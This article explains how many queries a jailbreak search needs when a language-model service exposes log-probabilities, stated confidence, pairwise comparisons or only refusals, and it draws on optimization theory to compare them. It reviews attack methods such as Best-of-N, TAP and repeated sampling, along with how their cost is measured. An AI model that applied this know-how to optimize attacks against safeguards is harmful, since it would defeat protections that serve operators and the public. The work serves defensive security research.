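# How many queries a jailbreak takes when a model returns scores, comparisons or only refusals

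## What counts as a query and what each kind of answer reveals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to help with a request it would normally refuse, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. People who look for jailbreaks, whether to misuse a model or to test it, often send a prompt, read the reply, change the prompt and send it again. Some services return numbers alongside the text, and a searcher can sometimes tell from them that a change helped even though the model still refused. Others return only text, and after a refusal the searcher knows little more than that the prompt failed. Developers choose which of these to offer. How many more queries does it take to find a jailbreak when they hide part of a model's output?

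Researchers usually measure the effort a jailbreak requires in queries, where a query is one input sent to the target model together with the model's reply. The general problem is called derivative-free optimization, the search for the best input to a function without access to its gradient (the direction in which the function rises fastest). Theorists in that field call whatever answers the queries an oracle and define it by the information it returns.

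### Refusals, filters and access

*SoK* (2026), a survey whose title stands for "Systematization of Knowledge", formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker transforms a harmful request into a new prompt, and a judge (a person or a program) answers yes or no to whether the model's reply fulfils the original request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because its wording may hide the intent of the original request.

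A refusal is a reply that declines the request, but a reply that doesn't refuse is not necessarily a successful jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models for the research group FAR.AI and told their human labellers to ignore how a reply opens. An apology followed by working instructions counted as a jailbreak, but a cheerful opening followed by nothing useful did not.

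Refusals come from the model's own training, but many services also add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the user's input, the model's output or both. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) assesses a reply at every step of its generation. A jailbreak prompt has to get past both the model's training and any classifiers, and a blocked reply may not show which of them stopped it.

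An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and can compute gradients and follow them directly on private hardware, where nobody counts queries. Black-box access means the attacker can only send queries. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes services that return numerical scores from those that return only text.

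### From scores to text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, which here is −0.45 for the most likely token and about −4 for the least likely.

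The service then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, controls how often it picks less likely tokens. In the toy example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers the top token's probability from 86.9% to 45.3% and raises the least likely token's to 7.9%.

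A model that samples its replies may refuse the same prompt a thousand times and then answer it. The success probability *p* is the chance that one try succeeds. With greedy decoding, a fixed prompt gets nearly the same reply each time, so *p* for that prompt is close to 0 or 1. The randomness then has to come from sampling new variants of the prompt.

### Two prompts, four interfaces

In an invented example, prompts A and B ask for the same forbidden thing, but A's success probability *p* is 0.0001 and B's is 0.00015. B is 50% more likely to succeed, so a searcher would like to keep it and drop A. The example also assumes that every harmful answer begins with one particular token and that no refusal does, so the probability that an answer begins with that token equals *p*.

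| What the caller sees | Type of feedback | What one query shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Scalar: a number for each query | About −9.21 for A or −8.80 for B, plus noise, if the token is on the list |
| Stated confidence | Coarse scalar | Most likely the lowest value, for A or for B |
| Stated comparison of A with B | Pairwise: one bit on which is better | "B", perhaps a little more often than "A" |
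| Text of the reply | Binary: one bit on a single prompt | A refusal, with probability 99.99% for A and 99.985% for B |

Two log-probability queries, one for each prompt, give a gap of 0.41 in B's favour, although the model almost certainly refused both. One reading of each prompt is enough to rank them only if the random error in the readings is well below 0.41. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, model this kind of interface as a function evaluation oracle, which returns the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, observed such error in practice. They sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and got log-probabilities that varied around an average, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's.

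The bigger problem is that the log-probability may be missing. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface returns them only on request. A token with a one-in-ten-thousand chance can easily miss the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which reads a model's ratings off a list of 20 tokens, fills such gaps with the smallest log-probability listed. That is reasonable for a survey question, but for A and B it would substitute another token's log-probability, and either prompt could rank higher. So scalar feedback can disappear at very low success probabilities, which is where a search against a well-defended model is likely to begin.

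Where a service returns only text, a searcher can still ask the model how confident it is. Zhang and colleagues tried this method, called verbalized confidence, on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that also reads images, while they gradually altered a picture to fool it. The model mostly rated its confidence at 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to register small improvements. Asking which of two pictures was closer to the goal worked much better. On average, the answers followed the true difference in logits, and the model preferred the worse picture only when the difference was small. But a much smaller Qwen model chose whichever picture came first, and GPT-4o mini refused to compare candidate jailbreaks.

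A comparison of this sort puts both candidates into one query, where scores need two. (With more than two candidates it becomes ranked feedback: their order, or only the winner.) Jamieson and colleagues define a comparison oracle as one whose answer is right with probability at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)},

where *f* is the function the searcher wants to improve, *x* and *y* are the two candidates, and δ₀, μ and κ describe how good the oracle is. If κ is 1, the oracle has the same edge over a coin toss however close the candidates are. If κ is 2, as it is when the comparison comes from two scores with ordinary bell-curve noise, the edge shrinks in proportion to the gap. Much then depends on what *f* is. Measured in probability, A and B differ by 0.00005 and the answer is close to a coin toss; measured in log-probability they differ by 0.41. The Qwen result, which used logits,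 favours the second reading, though it comes from pictures and not from prompts this weak.

A single query with either prompt almost certainly returns a refusal, and telling A from B by refusals alone takes hundreds of thousands of tries. An automated judge makes this harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly passes. The automated judges of Timm and colleagues had an FPR of 2.3%. At that rate, prompt A would produce about 230 false successes for each real one. The error rate on flat refusals is presumably much lower, and an attacker can read the flagged replies, but even an error rate far below 2.3% would hide a difference of 0.00005.

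### Three goals with different prices

An attacker who wants one success on one request can keep resampling the same prompt instead of searching for a better one. Prompt A succeeds after 10,000 tries on average. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt whose chance of success per sample, *p*, is at least 0.01 has at least a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% with a single reply each. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, but most of the rise probably comes from the extra samples.

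The type of feedback matters far more when the searcher wants reliable success on one request. That requires a prompt with *p* near 1, and resampling A or B does not raise *p*. The searcher has to raise it several-thousandfold through many small improvements, each about as hard to detect as the step from A to B.

A universal jailbreak is one attack that works across many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* requires it to work on the "vast majority" of them, while Timm and colleagues set the bar at 75% of the test requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Checking whether a candidate meets this standard is itself a large expense. Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 samples, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the survivors on 103. The number 103 comes from allowing a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is only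 75% and requiring an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%. For the model Grok 4.5, the median estimated cost across five domains was $164 with the 8-sample screen and $925 without it. Neither estimate accounts for an attacker learning from replies, because every attack in the pool was fixed in advance.

### Why published counts disagree

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within its query budget. It counts requests rather than tries, so a method can score higher by making more tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one method scored 0.89 with 392 sampled replies per request and the other scored 0.31 with one.

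*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter counting rules. Every reply the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked replies, warm-up rounds and each sample in a batch. A failed run is counted as using its whole budget. Under these rules, the ranking of attacks depends on the call limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, in which a helper model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls. Best-of-N, which keeps sending random variations, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

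Calls to helper models go in a separate column, and they can outnumber the queries. With the target capped at 20 calls, TAP made about 50 helper calls per request. Helper calls cost money, but the target's operator never sees them, so whether they matter depends on the question. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses tokens per query as its measure of cost, which distinguishes between attacks that make the same number of queries. None of these measures includes the human work that goes into a good starting template.

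Failed runs probably distort averages the most. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average budget spent across all runs, divided by the success rate. Zhang and colleagues report 40% success against Claude Sonnet 4, with a mean of 79.3 queries and a limit of 200. If the failed 60% had all used 200 queries, the mean over all runs would be at least 120, so the published mean either excludes failed runs or includes some that stopped early. Adding 200 queries for each failure gives about 379 queries per success, nearly five times the published mean.

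### Upper bounds, lower bounds and their notation

Theorists study query complexity, the number of queries the best possible method needs to reach a stated goal, usually in the worst case over a class of problems. They prove an upper bound by giving a method and showing that it never needs more than a given number of queries. To prove a lower bound, they must show that no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can guarantee reaching the goal with fewer than a given number. A defender who hopes to keep attackers out by hiding outputs wants a lower bound.

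The notation describes how a quantity grows with the size of the problem, *n*. For large *n*, O(*n*) means at most some constant times *n*, Ω(*n*) means at least some constant times *n*, and Θ(*n*) means both. Õ(*n*) is like O(*n*) but also ignores logarithmic factors, so a method that takes *n*(log *n*)² queries is Õ(*n*), even though the ignored factor is about 48 when *n* is 1,000.

Jamieson and colleagues, for example, study smooth bowl-shaped functions of *n* variables, observed with noise of variance σ². They prove that getting within ε of the minimum takes Ω(*n*σ²/ε²) queries, and their own method takes Õ(*n*³σ²/ε²). Both bounds scale with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the queries. The bounds differ by a factor of *n*², which is 10,000 for 100 variables, and the true complexity could lie anywhere between them.

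Constants can matter just as much. A method that needs 3*n* queries and one that needs 3,000*n* are both O(*n*), but an attacker's query budget may allow only the first. A worst-case lower bound guarantees only that some problem in the class is that hard, so a particular model may be much easier to break.

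## Theory for scores, comparisons and rankings

Theorists know most about searches on bowl-shaped (convex) functions, where moving downhill never leads to a dead end. If one such search takes more queries than another, the difference is probably due to the feedback. The theorems therefore show how many queries each kind of feedback requires when there are no other obstacles. Searching over prompts is not a convex problem, and only experiments can show how far these results apply to it.

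By convention, theorists minimize. A searcher who wants to raise the probability of a harmful answer would minimize the negative of its logarithm.

### Convexity, smoothness and accuracy

The search tries to minimize a function *f* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the dimension of the problem. The function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function can have flat stretches, but every local minimum is also a global minimum. The function is smooth, with constant *L*, if moving a distance *s* changes the gradient by at most *L* × *s*. This rules out kinks and limits how sharply the graph can bend. The search starts within a distance *R* of a minimum and aims to find a point where *f* is within ε of its lowest possible value.

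These quantities combine into one measure of relative accuracy, *A* = *LR*²/ε. The starting value of a smooth function is at most *LR*²/2 above its minimum, so with *A* = 10,000 the searcher has to shrink the largest possible starting gap by a factor of 5,000. *A* doesn't depend on the units of *f*, because multiplying every value of *f* by ten multiplies both *L* and the matching ε by ten.

### How many scores a search needs

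A searcher without access to the gradient can estimate it from function values. The method of finite differences changes one of the *d* numbers by a small step *h* and divides the resulting change in *f* by *h*. Doing this for every number takes *d* + 1 values, including the one at the current point. Smoothness keeps the error in each slope below *Lh*/2, so exact values and a tiny step give almost the true gradient. On a quadratic function, stepping both ways in each number gives the exact gradient from 2*d* values.

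The gradient gives the direction to move. Plain gradient descent needs on the order of *A* steps. Accelerated methods, which also use the directions of earlier steps, need only on the order of √*A*, so making the goal 100 times more precise takes 10 times as many steps. Each step uses about *d* values, so the total is O(*d*√*A*). For *d* = 100 and *A* = 10,000, this is 10,000 values, ignoring constants.

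Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved that no method can improve on this rate when *A* lies between 32 and *d*². Any method that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every function in the class needs at least (*d*/4096) × min{*d*, √*A*} values, even if it can make random choices, use unlimited computation and receive values with infinitely many digits. The hard cases are quadratics, each defined by an unknown matrix with about *d*²/2 independent entries, and an exact value gives only one linear measurement of that matrix. Above *A* = *d*² this lower bound stops growing, because (*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)/2 values (5,151 for 100 variables) are enough to reconstruct a quadratic completely.

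At *d* = 100 and *A* = 10,000, this lower bound guarantees a defender only 3 queries. Dorn and colleagues also prove a simpler minimum of 5*d*/16, which raises the guarantee to 32. The main formula gives a higher minimum only when *d* and √*A* both exceed 1,280. The theory therefore establishes how the number of queries grows, but at this size the upper bound of 10,000 is still about 300 times the guaranteed minimum.

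### Comparisons give the direction but not the length

Suppose the service only reports which of two points has the lower value, and the gradient at the current point is (3, −4). With scores, finite differences would return both numbers. By comparing the current point with points a tiny step away, the searcher learns that *f* rises along the first coordinate and falls along the second. Another comparison shows that the second slope is steeper. The searcher then tries steps that mix the two coordinates, halving the range of possible mixtures with each answer, and closes in on the mixture that leaves *f* level. That mixture gives the ratio of the slopes, 3 to 4, so the steepest way down is (−0.6, 0.8).

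A gradient of (300, −400) would have produced the same answers. Multiplying *f* by 100 changes no comparison, and neither does any other transformation that preserves the order of the values. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the gradient's length, however many are made. This partly helps a searcher, because with exact comparisons it makes no difference whether *f* is a probability or its logarithm, and only one of the two needs to be well behaved.

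Finding the direction in this way takes more queries than using finite differences. In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) count 2*d* − 1 + (*d* − 1)⌈log₂(16√*d*/ξ)⌉ comparisons to estimate a direction of length 1 with an error of at most ξ/2, where *d* is the number of variables. For 100 variables and the precision that their method requires at *A* = 10,000, that is 2,575 comparisons, whereas finite differences need 101 values.

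The missing length is a further obstacle, because standard accelerated methods use it to set the size of each step. Before November 2026 it was an open question whether comparisons alone could support acceleration at all. The best earlier comparison methods took either Õ(*dA*) or Õ(*d*²) comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran found one that takes

O(√*A* [*d* log(2*dA*) + log²(2*A*)]),

which is Õ(*d*√*A*), the same as with exact values apart from logarithms.

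In each round of their method, the searcher estimates the downhill direction and finds the lowest point along that line. The searcher then finds the lowest point on a plane through the original starting point, the point just found and the sum of all the directions so far. The gradient there is at right angles to this sum, so the sum of *K* directions has a length of only √*K*, which gives an error of at most 2*LR*²/*K*² after *K* rounds. None of these steps uses the gradient's length, and a searcher can find the low points by comparisons alone. With perfect searches, 142 rounds would be enough for *A* = 10,000. The comparison version uses approximate searches and runs for 1,000 rounds.

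| Feedback and method | Formula, constants set aside | *d* = 100, *A* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, finite differences with acceleration | *d*√*A* | 10,000 |
| Comparisons, Richtárik and Mahran | √*A* [*d* log(2*dA*) + log²(2*A*)] | about 155,000 |
| Comparisons, earlier descent method | *dA*, before logarithms | 1,000,000 |
| Comparisons, cutting planes | *d*² log *A* log(*dA*) | about 1,270,000 |

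The last method repeatedly discards the part of the space that cannot contain the minimum. When *A* = *d*², as in the table, its Õ(*d*²) bound equals the new method's Õ(*d*√*A*), so the new method's advantage there comes entirely from the logarithmic factors. The advantage is clearer at lower accuracy. With *A* = 100, the leading terms are 1,000 for the new method and 10,000 for both older methods.

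By these formulas, hiding the scores but leaving exact comparisons multiplies the number of queries by about 15. This factor grows slowly with the number of variables, reaching about 19 at 10,000. It cannot be much smaller than 1, because two exact values determine one comparison. For the same reason, half of any lower bound on value queries is a lower bound on comparisons, which makes the new method optimal up to logarithmic factors for *A* between 32 and *d*².

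The paper's constants are large. Estimating directions alone would take about 2.6 million comparisons in the example, before any searches along lines and planes. The searcher must also know *L* and *R* in advance, and the comparisons must be exact even for extremely small differences. Even at *A* = 100, the search on the plane has to find the lowest value to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ times *LR*², which ordinary computer arithmetic may not resolve. Richtárik and Mahran, who developed the paper in collaboration with AI, report that an automated research framework called Long Tails listed a method with nearly the same bound at about the same time. The two results show that a defender who removes exact scores but leaves exact comparisons cannot count on more than a logarithmic increase in the number of queries this kind of problem takes, though neither result gives a practical search method.

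### What noise changes

Finite differences need accurate readings, because dividing by a small step *h* magnifies any random error in them. A larger step magnifies the error less, but the function's curvature then distorts the slope estimate. Jamieson and colleagues proved that no method fully avoids this problem, even on strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction and are among the easiest to minimize. On these functions, the error after *T* queries falls in proportion to 1/*T* with noisy gradients, but can fall no faster than 1/√*T* with noisy function values.

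Their comparison oracle also makes mistakes, and its exponent κ controls how quickly the answers become unreliable as the true values of two candidates get closer. Comparing two scores with normally distributed noise gives κ = 2. If the true values differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation σ, the better candidate scores higher 52.8% of the time, and at half that gap it scores higher 51.4% of the time. Halving the gap therefore halves the edge over a coin toss, which takes four times as many repeats to detect. Noise with a sharper peak in the middle gives values of κ between 1 and 2.

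The lower bounds depend on κ as follows.

| Feedback | Error after *T* queries is at least of order | Queries for a tenth of the error, at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy values | √(*d*σ²/*T*) | 100 times as many |
| Comparisons, κ = 2 | √(*d*/*T*) | 100 times as many |
| Comparisons, κ = 1.5 | *d*/*T* | 10 times as many |
| Comparisons, κ = 1 | e^(−*cT*/*d*), for some constant *c* | a fixed number more, proportional to *d* |

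For any κ above 1, the general formula is (*d*/*T*)^(1/(2(κ−1))).

The proof uses many functions that look almost alike but have their minima in different places. With 80 variables, for example, Jamieson and colleagues can choose at least 1,024 functions, all with the same bowl shape, whose lowest points lie at different corners of a tiny cube. Any two of these corners differ in at least 10 of the 80 coordinates, so a searcher who gets close enough to the true minimum has in effect identified the right function. The number of functions doubles with every eight extra variables, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to *d*.

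Let *g* be the largest difference between any two bowls at any point. A score with bell-curve noise then gives at most *g*²/(2σ²) units of evidence for one bowl over another, so the searcher needs on the order of *d*σ²/*g*² scores. Choosing the wrong bowl causes an error proportional to *g*. Setting the number of scores to *T* and solving for *g* gives the first row of the table. After *T* scores, bowls that differ by less than about √(*d*σ²/*T*) remain hard to tell apart.

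The same argument works for comparisons. When κ is 2, switching from one bowl to another changes the probability of an answer at most in proportion to *g*. The evidence from a slightly biased coin grows with the square of its bias, so *g* again enters as *g*². The error therefore falls as 1/√*T*, as it does with noisy scores. A score has many more digits than a one-bit answer, but nearly all of them are noise when the differences that matter are far smaller than the noise.

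Comparisons of fixed reliability (κ = 1) do much better than noisy scores. As the search approaches the minimum, the remaining candidates differ by less and less, and scores with a constant σ can no longer separate them. A comparison that is right 75% of the time however close the candidates are remains as informative at the end of the search as at the start. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes a million times as many noisy scores, but with κ = 1 the number of comparisons needs to grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy or a power of that logarithm. A searcher can always turn two scores into a comparison, but if the scores have bell-curve noise, that comparison becomes less reliable as the candidates get closer. Fixed reliability would take something like perfect comparisons with one answer in four flipped at random.

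Jamieson and colleagues also give a method that uses only comparisons. It picks one of the *d* coordinates at random, searches along it by repeated halving, and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. When κ is above 1, comparing two nearly equal candidates could go on forever, so the method tests several points along the line. Among three equally spaced points on a strongly convex curve, at least two must differ noticeably in value. The method's error is at most of order *d*(*d*/*T*)^(1/(2(κ−1))), which has the best possible dependence on *T* but an extra factor of *d*. For κ = 1, the upper bound is e^(−*c*√(*T*/*d*)), which shrinks more slowly than the lower bound.

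Later work has mostly filled this gap. In *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*, Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023) give a method for strongly convex functions that takes order *d* log(1/ε) exact comparisons, multiplied by a factor for how stretched the function's bowl shape is. They also note that the κ = 1 lower bound of Jamieson and colleagues relies on noise and does not cover exact answers, and they supply a counting argument that does. A ball holds roughly (1/ε)^*d* possible minima spaced ε apart, and in the worst case one comparison eliminates at most half of them, so narrowing them down to one takes at least order *d* log(1/ε) comparisons.

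A searcher whose comparisons have a known, fixed reliability can also use the accelerated method, by repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer. If every answer is right 75% of the time, then repeating each of 155,000 comparisons 120 times keeps the chance of even one wrong majority below 5%, for a total of about 19 million comparisons. Repeating helps only if the errors are independent. It doesn't help with an oracle that always gives the same wrong answer to the same question, a case Richtárik and Mahran leave open. They also leave open the best rate when noise gets worse as candidates get closer in score, which includes κ = 2. The small logarithmic penalty for having comparisons instead of scores therefore applies when comparisons are exact or have a fixed reliability, and no one has yet shown that it holds under ordinary measurement noise.

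### Several candidates at once

Saha and colleagues study two ways for a searcher to compare many candidates at a time, starting with the case where answers are exact. If the searcher sends *m* separate pairs in parallel and gets an answer for each, the number of rounds falls by a factor of min{*m*, *d*}. If the searcher sends *m* candidates together and learns only which one is best, the number of rounds falls by a factor of only min{log *m*, *d*}.

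The parallel version saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries a defender can count. With *d* = 100, sending 100 pairs per round cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 100, but each round contains 100 comparisons. The gain stops at *m* = *d* because the gradient has only *d* components to find. Saving time matters to an attacker who is in a hurry or whose target's operator reacts slowly.

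When the model returns only the winner, a single query is enough if the interface accepts all the candidates in one input. Saha and colleagues arrange the candidates so that one answer gives several independent comparisons. For eight candidates, the searcher picks three random directions and places a candidate at each corner of the small box that they span. Each corner has three neighbours, reached by reversing one of the three directions. The winning corner beats all three, which gives three independent comparisons. It also beats the other four corners, but those results add little. With 1,024 candidates, the same design gives ten comparisons and makes the search ten times faster. If the service charges by the token, submitting that many candidates costs more than the faster search saves.

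No other design can do much better, at least for strongly convex functions. An answer that names one of *m* candidates has only *m* possible values, so in the worst case at least 1/*m* of the possible minima remain after each query. The searcher therefore needs on the order of (*d*/log *m*) log(1/ε) queries.

Even the logarithmic gain depends on the kind of noise. Saha and colleagues assume that the answer is the true winner with a fixed probability, whatever the size of the group. They note that earlier research on choices from a finite list found that larger groups may not help at all if each candidate's probability of winning depends on its quality relative to the others. In that model, a larger group also makes the winner more random.

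The basic descent method in this work takes order *dA* comparisons when *f* is smooth and convex but not strongly convex. In 2023 Saha and colleagues did not know whether a matching lower bound existed. The √*A* method of Richtárik and Mahran rules out such a bound when comparisons are exact and the searcher may query any point.

A full ranking gives more information than the winner alone. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) analyses a method that draws *N* random points around the current one and obtains their order. The method then moves towards the average of the best quarter and away from the average of the worst quarter. An earlier method, ZO-RankSGD, instead builds a graph of the results for every pair of points, and its computation grows with *N*² rather than *N*.

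In December 2025 Ye proved that the simpler method needs on the order of *d*/ε queries on strongly convex functions. Without assuming convexity, it needs on the order of *d*/ε² queries to reach a point where the gradient nearly vanishes. Both rates match the best known for methods that use noisy scores. The second result covers a much wider class of functions but guarantees less, because such a point can be a local minimum far above the global one.

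The *d*/ε rate doesn't contradict the lower bound from Jamieson and colleagues, which is of order *d*σ²/ε² for noisy scores on strongly convex functions, because the two results assume different noise. In Ye's setting, the same random draw affects every candidate in a round, so much of the noise cancels when the oracle ranks them. Jamieson and colleagues give each reading an independent error, and they warn against comparing results across the two settings. A searcher who sends candidates in separate queries can't assume that the noise will cancel.

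### Bit strings, where scores can be worth far more

On smooth, bowl-shaped functions, exact scores reduce the number of queries by little more than a logarithmic factor compared with exact comparisons, but no such rule holds for discrete problems. In the simplest discrete problem, a search for a hidden string of *n* bits, two standard test functions show how much the reduction can depend on how the score is defined.

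OneMax scores each guess by the number of positions that match the hidden string, as in a game of Mastermind with two colours and only black pegs. BinaryValue gives the positions weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(*n*−1), and adds up the weights of those that match. The hidden string has the highest score in both cases, so the searcher now tries to maximize the score.

A OneMax score for *n* = 1,000 is one of 1,001 numbers, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. Finding 1,000 hidden bits therefore takes at least about 100 queries. Erdős and Rényi showed in the 1960s that the scores of a set of random guesses, of order *n*/log *n* in number, almost certainly identify the target (Doerr, 2018, *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*). Later work reduced the number of guesses to about 2*n*/log₂ *n*, or 200 for *n* = 1,000. This is about twice the lower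 bound because random guesses nearly always score close to *n*/2, so most of the possible scores hardly ever occur.

Working out the target from these scores can take a lot of computation, which query complexity does not include. Doerr's extreme example is finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network. This problem is computationally hard, but its query complexity is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1 for *n* nodes, because a searcher can ask about every possible link, compute the answer offline for as long as necessary and then submit it.

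Doerr and Winzen (2011), in *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, studied a searcher that sees only how each new guess ranks among all the earlier ones, including ties. OneMax still takes Θ(*n*/log *n*) guesses. With enough random guesses, every score near *n*/2 occurs at least once, so neighbouring groups of tied guesses near the middle of the ranking differ by exactly one point. To find which group scored *n*/2, the searcher takes a guess from the middle of the ranking and submits it again with every bit flipped. The two scores add up to *n*, so *n*/2 lies halfway between them. The searcher can then recover the scores by counting outwards from there.

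The proof for the ranking method uses about 9*n*/ln *n* random guesses, which is roughly 1,300 for *n* = 1,000 bits. Flipping one bit at a time and keeping each improvement takes at most 1,001 queries at that size. The ranking method needs fewer queries only above about 8,000 bits.

Losing access to scores drastically increases the number of queries needed for BinaryValue. Suppose that the hidden string is 1011 and the weights from left to right are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The guess 1101 scores 9, which is 1001 in binary, and each 1 marks a position where the guess is correct. The searcher flips the other two bits and has the answer on the second query. A searcher who does not know which position has which weight needs a few more queries. Each one flips about half the positions in every group that the searcher cannot yet tell apart, until every position has its own pattern of flips. Doerr and Winzen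 show that ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 2 queries are always enough, which is 12 for *n* = 1,000.

With ranks alone, BinaryValue takes more than *n* − 1 queries on average in the worst case, or more than 999 for *n* = 1,000, even if the searcher knows all the weights. The earlier guesses 1101 and 1011 differ in the two middle positions, but the position worth 4 outweighs the one worth 2, so the ranking shows only which guess has the right bit in the heavier position. Doerr and Winzen prove that most of the *t*(*t* − 1)/2 pairs among *t* guesses repeat the same information, and that ranking all *t* guesses reveals at most *t* − 1 bits of the target. Flipping one bit at a time is therefore close to the best method.

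The advantage of scores here depends on reading them in full. For *n* = 1,000, a BinaryValue score can have 302 digits. If a service rounded it to seven significant digits and did not indicate its size, each answer would carry at most about 23 bits, and finding the target would take at least 43 queries instead of 12. Precision alone is not enough, however. An exact value of a smooth bowl has infinitely many digits, but the searcher still needs order *d*√*A* such values because the location of the minimum cannot be read from the digits. In the extreme case of a needle-in-a-haystack function, which is 0 everywhere except at the target, even an exact score is no more informative than a yes or no.

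## Theory for yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer and a comparison each give the searcher one bit. A comparison is useful almost anywhere because it describes the difference between two prompts, while a yes-or-no answer is useful mainly near the boundary between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers.

Suppose every prompt has a hidden score, and the model answers only prompts that score below 10. The searcher tries two prompts, which score 50 and 51. A comparison shows which is better and therefore which way to go. A yes-or-no interface returns two refusals, as it would for scores of 11 and 1,000, because its replies differ only when the two prompts lie on opposite sides of 10. The method of Richtárik and Mahran reaches the minimum in Õ(*d*√*A*) exact comparisons without starting near any boundary. Nothing similar is possible with yes-or-no answers, because far from the boundary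 the searcher gets the same reply whichever way they move.

### Starting from a known success

Theorists call this kind of interface a membership oracle. The searcher chooses a point in *n* dimensions and learns whether it lies in a hidden set *K*. The usual task is linear optimization, which means finding the point of *K* where a known linear function, such as the sum of the coordinates, is largest. If *K* is the set of prompts that work, the linear function might measure something else the attacker wants, such as how closely the prompt keeps to the original request.

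The standard theorems assume that *K* is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They also assume that the searcher knows a ball of radius *r* inside *K* and a larger ball of radius *R* that contains *K*. The center of the small ball is then a known success, and every point within *r* of it also succeeds. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) shows that Õ(*n*²) queries are enough under these assumptions. For *n* = 100, that is 10,000 queries before logarithmic factors. Earlier methods based on random walks took about *n*^4.5, or a billion.

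The method uses the known success to get numbers from yes-or-no replies. The searcher draws a line from a point inside *K* to a point outside it, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. Twenty replies locate the boundary to within a millionth of the line's length. Every reply is informative because the searcher always tests a point between a known success and a known failure.

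The searcher can apply finite differences to distances to the boundary instead of scores, by shifting the start of the line slightly along each coordinate in turn. With 100 coordinates, two measurements per coordinate and 20 replies per measurement, the searcher needs 4,000 queries to learn how the boundary tilts in every direction. The searcher can then construct a plane that has *K* on one side, up to a small error.

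Sharp edges in the boundary could spoil these measurements. Lee and colleagues choose the measuring points at random because they proved that a convex function is nearly linear on almost every sufficiently small region. A standard cutting method needs only Õ(*n*) such planes to find the best point, for a total of Õ(*n*²) queries. This total depends on the two radii only through the logarithm of *R*/*r*, so a starting ball a million times smaller raises it only slightly, as long as the searcher knows where the ball is.

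*A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026) proved that no method can do much better. Any method, including a randomized one, needs Ω(*n*²/log² *n*) membership queries on some convex set, even if it only has to estimate the largest value to within a factor of 2.

The hard cases in Vempala's proof are long, narrow, slanted boxes that point in random directions. Each box comes in two lengths, one three times the other. A query distinguishes the two only if it lands beyond the end of the short version but inside the long one, so the searcher needs to know the direction of the long axis quite precisely. That direction depends on *n* − 1 hidden pairs of walls, each described by *n* numbers, for a total of about *n*² numbers.

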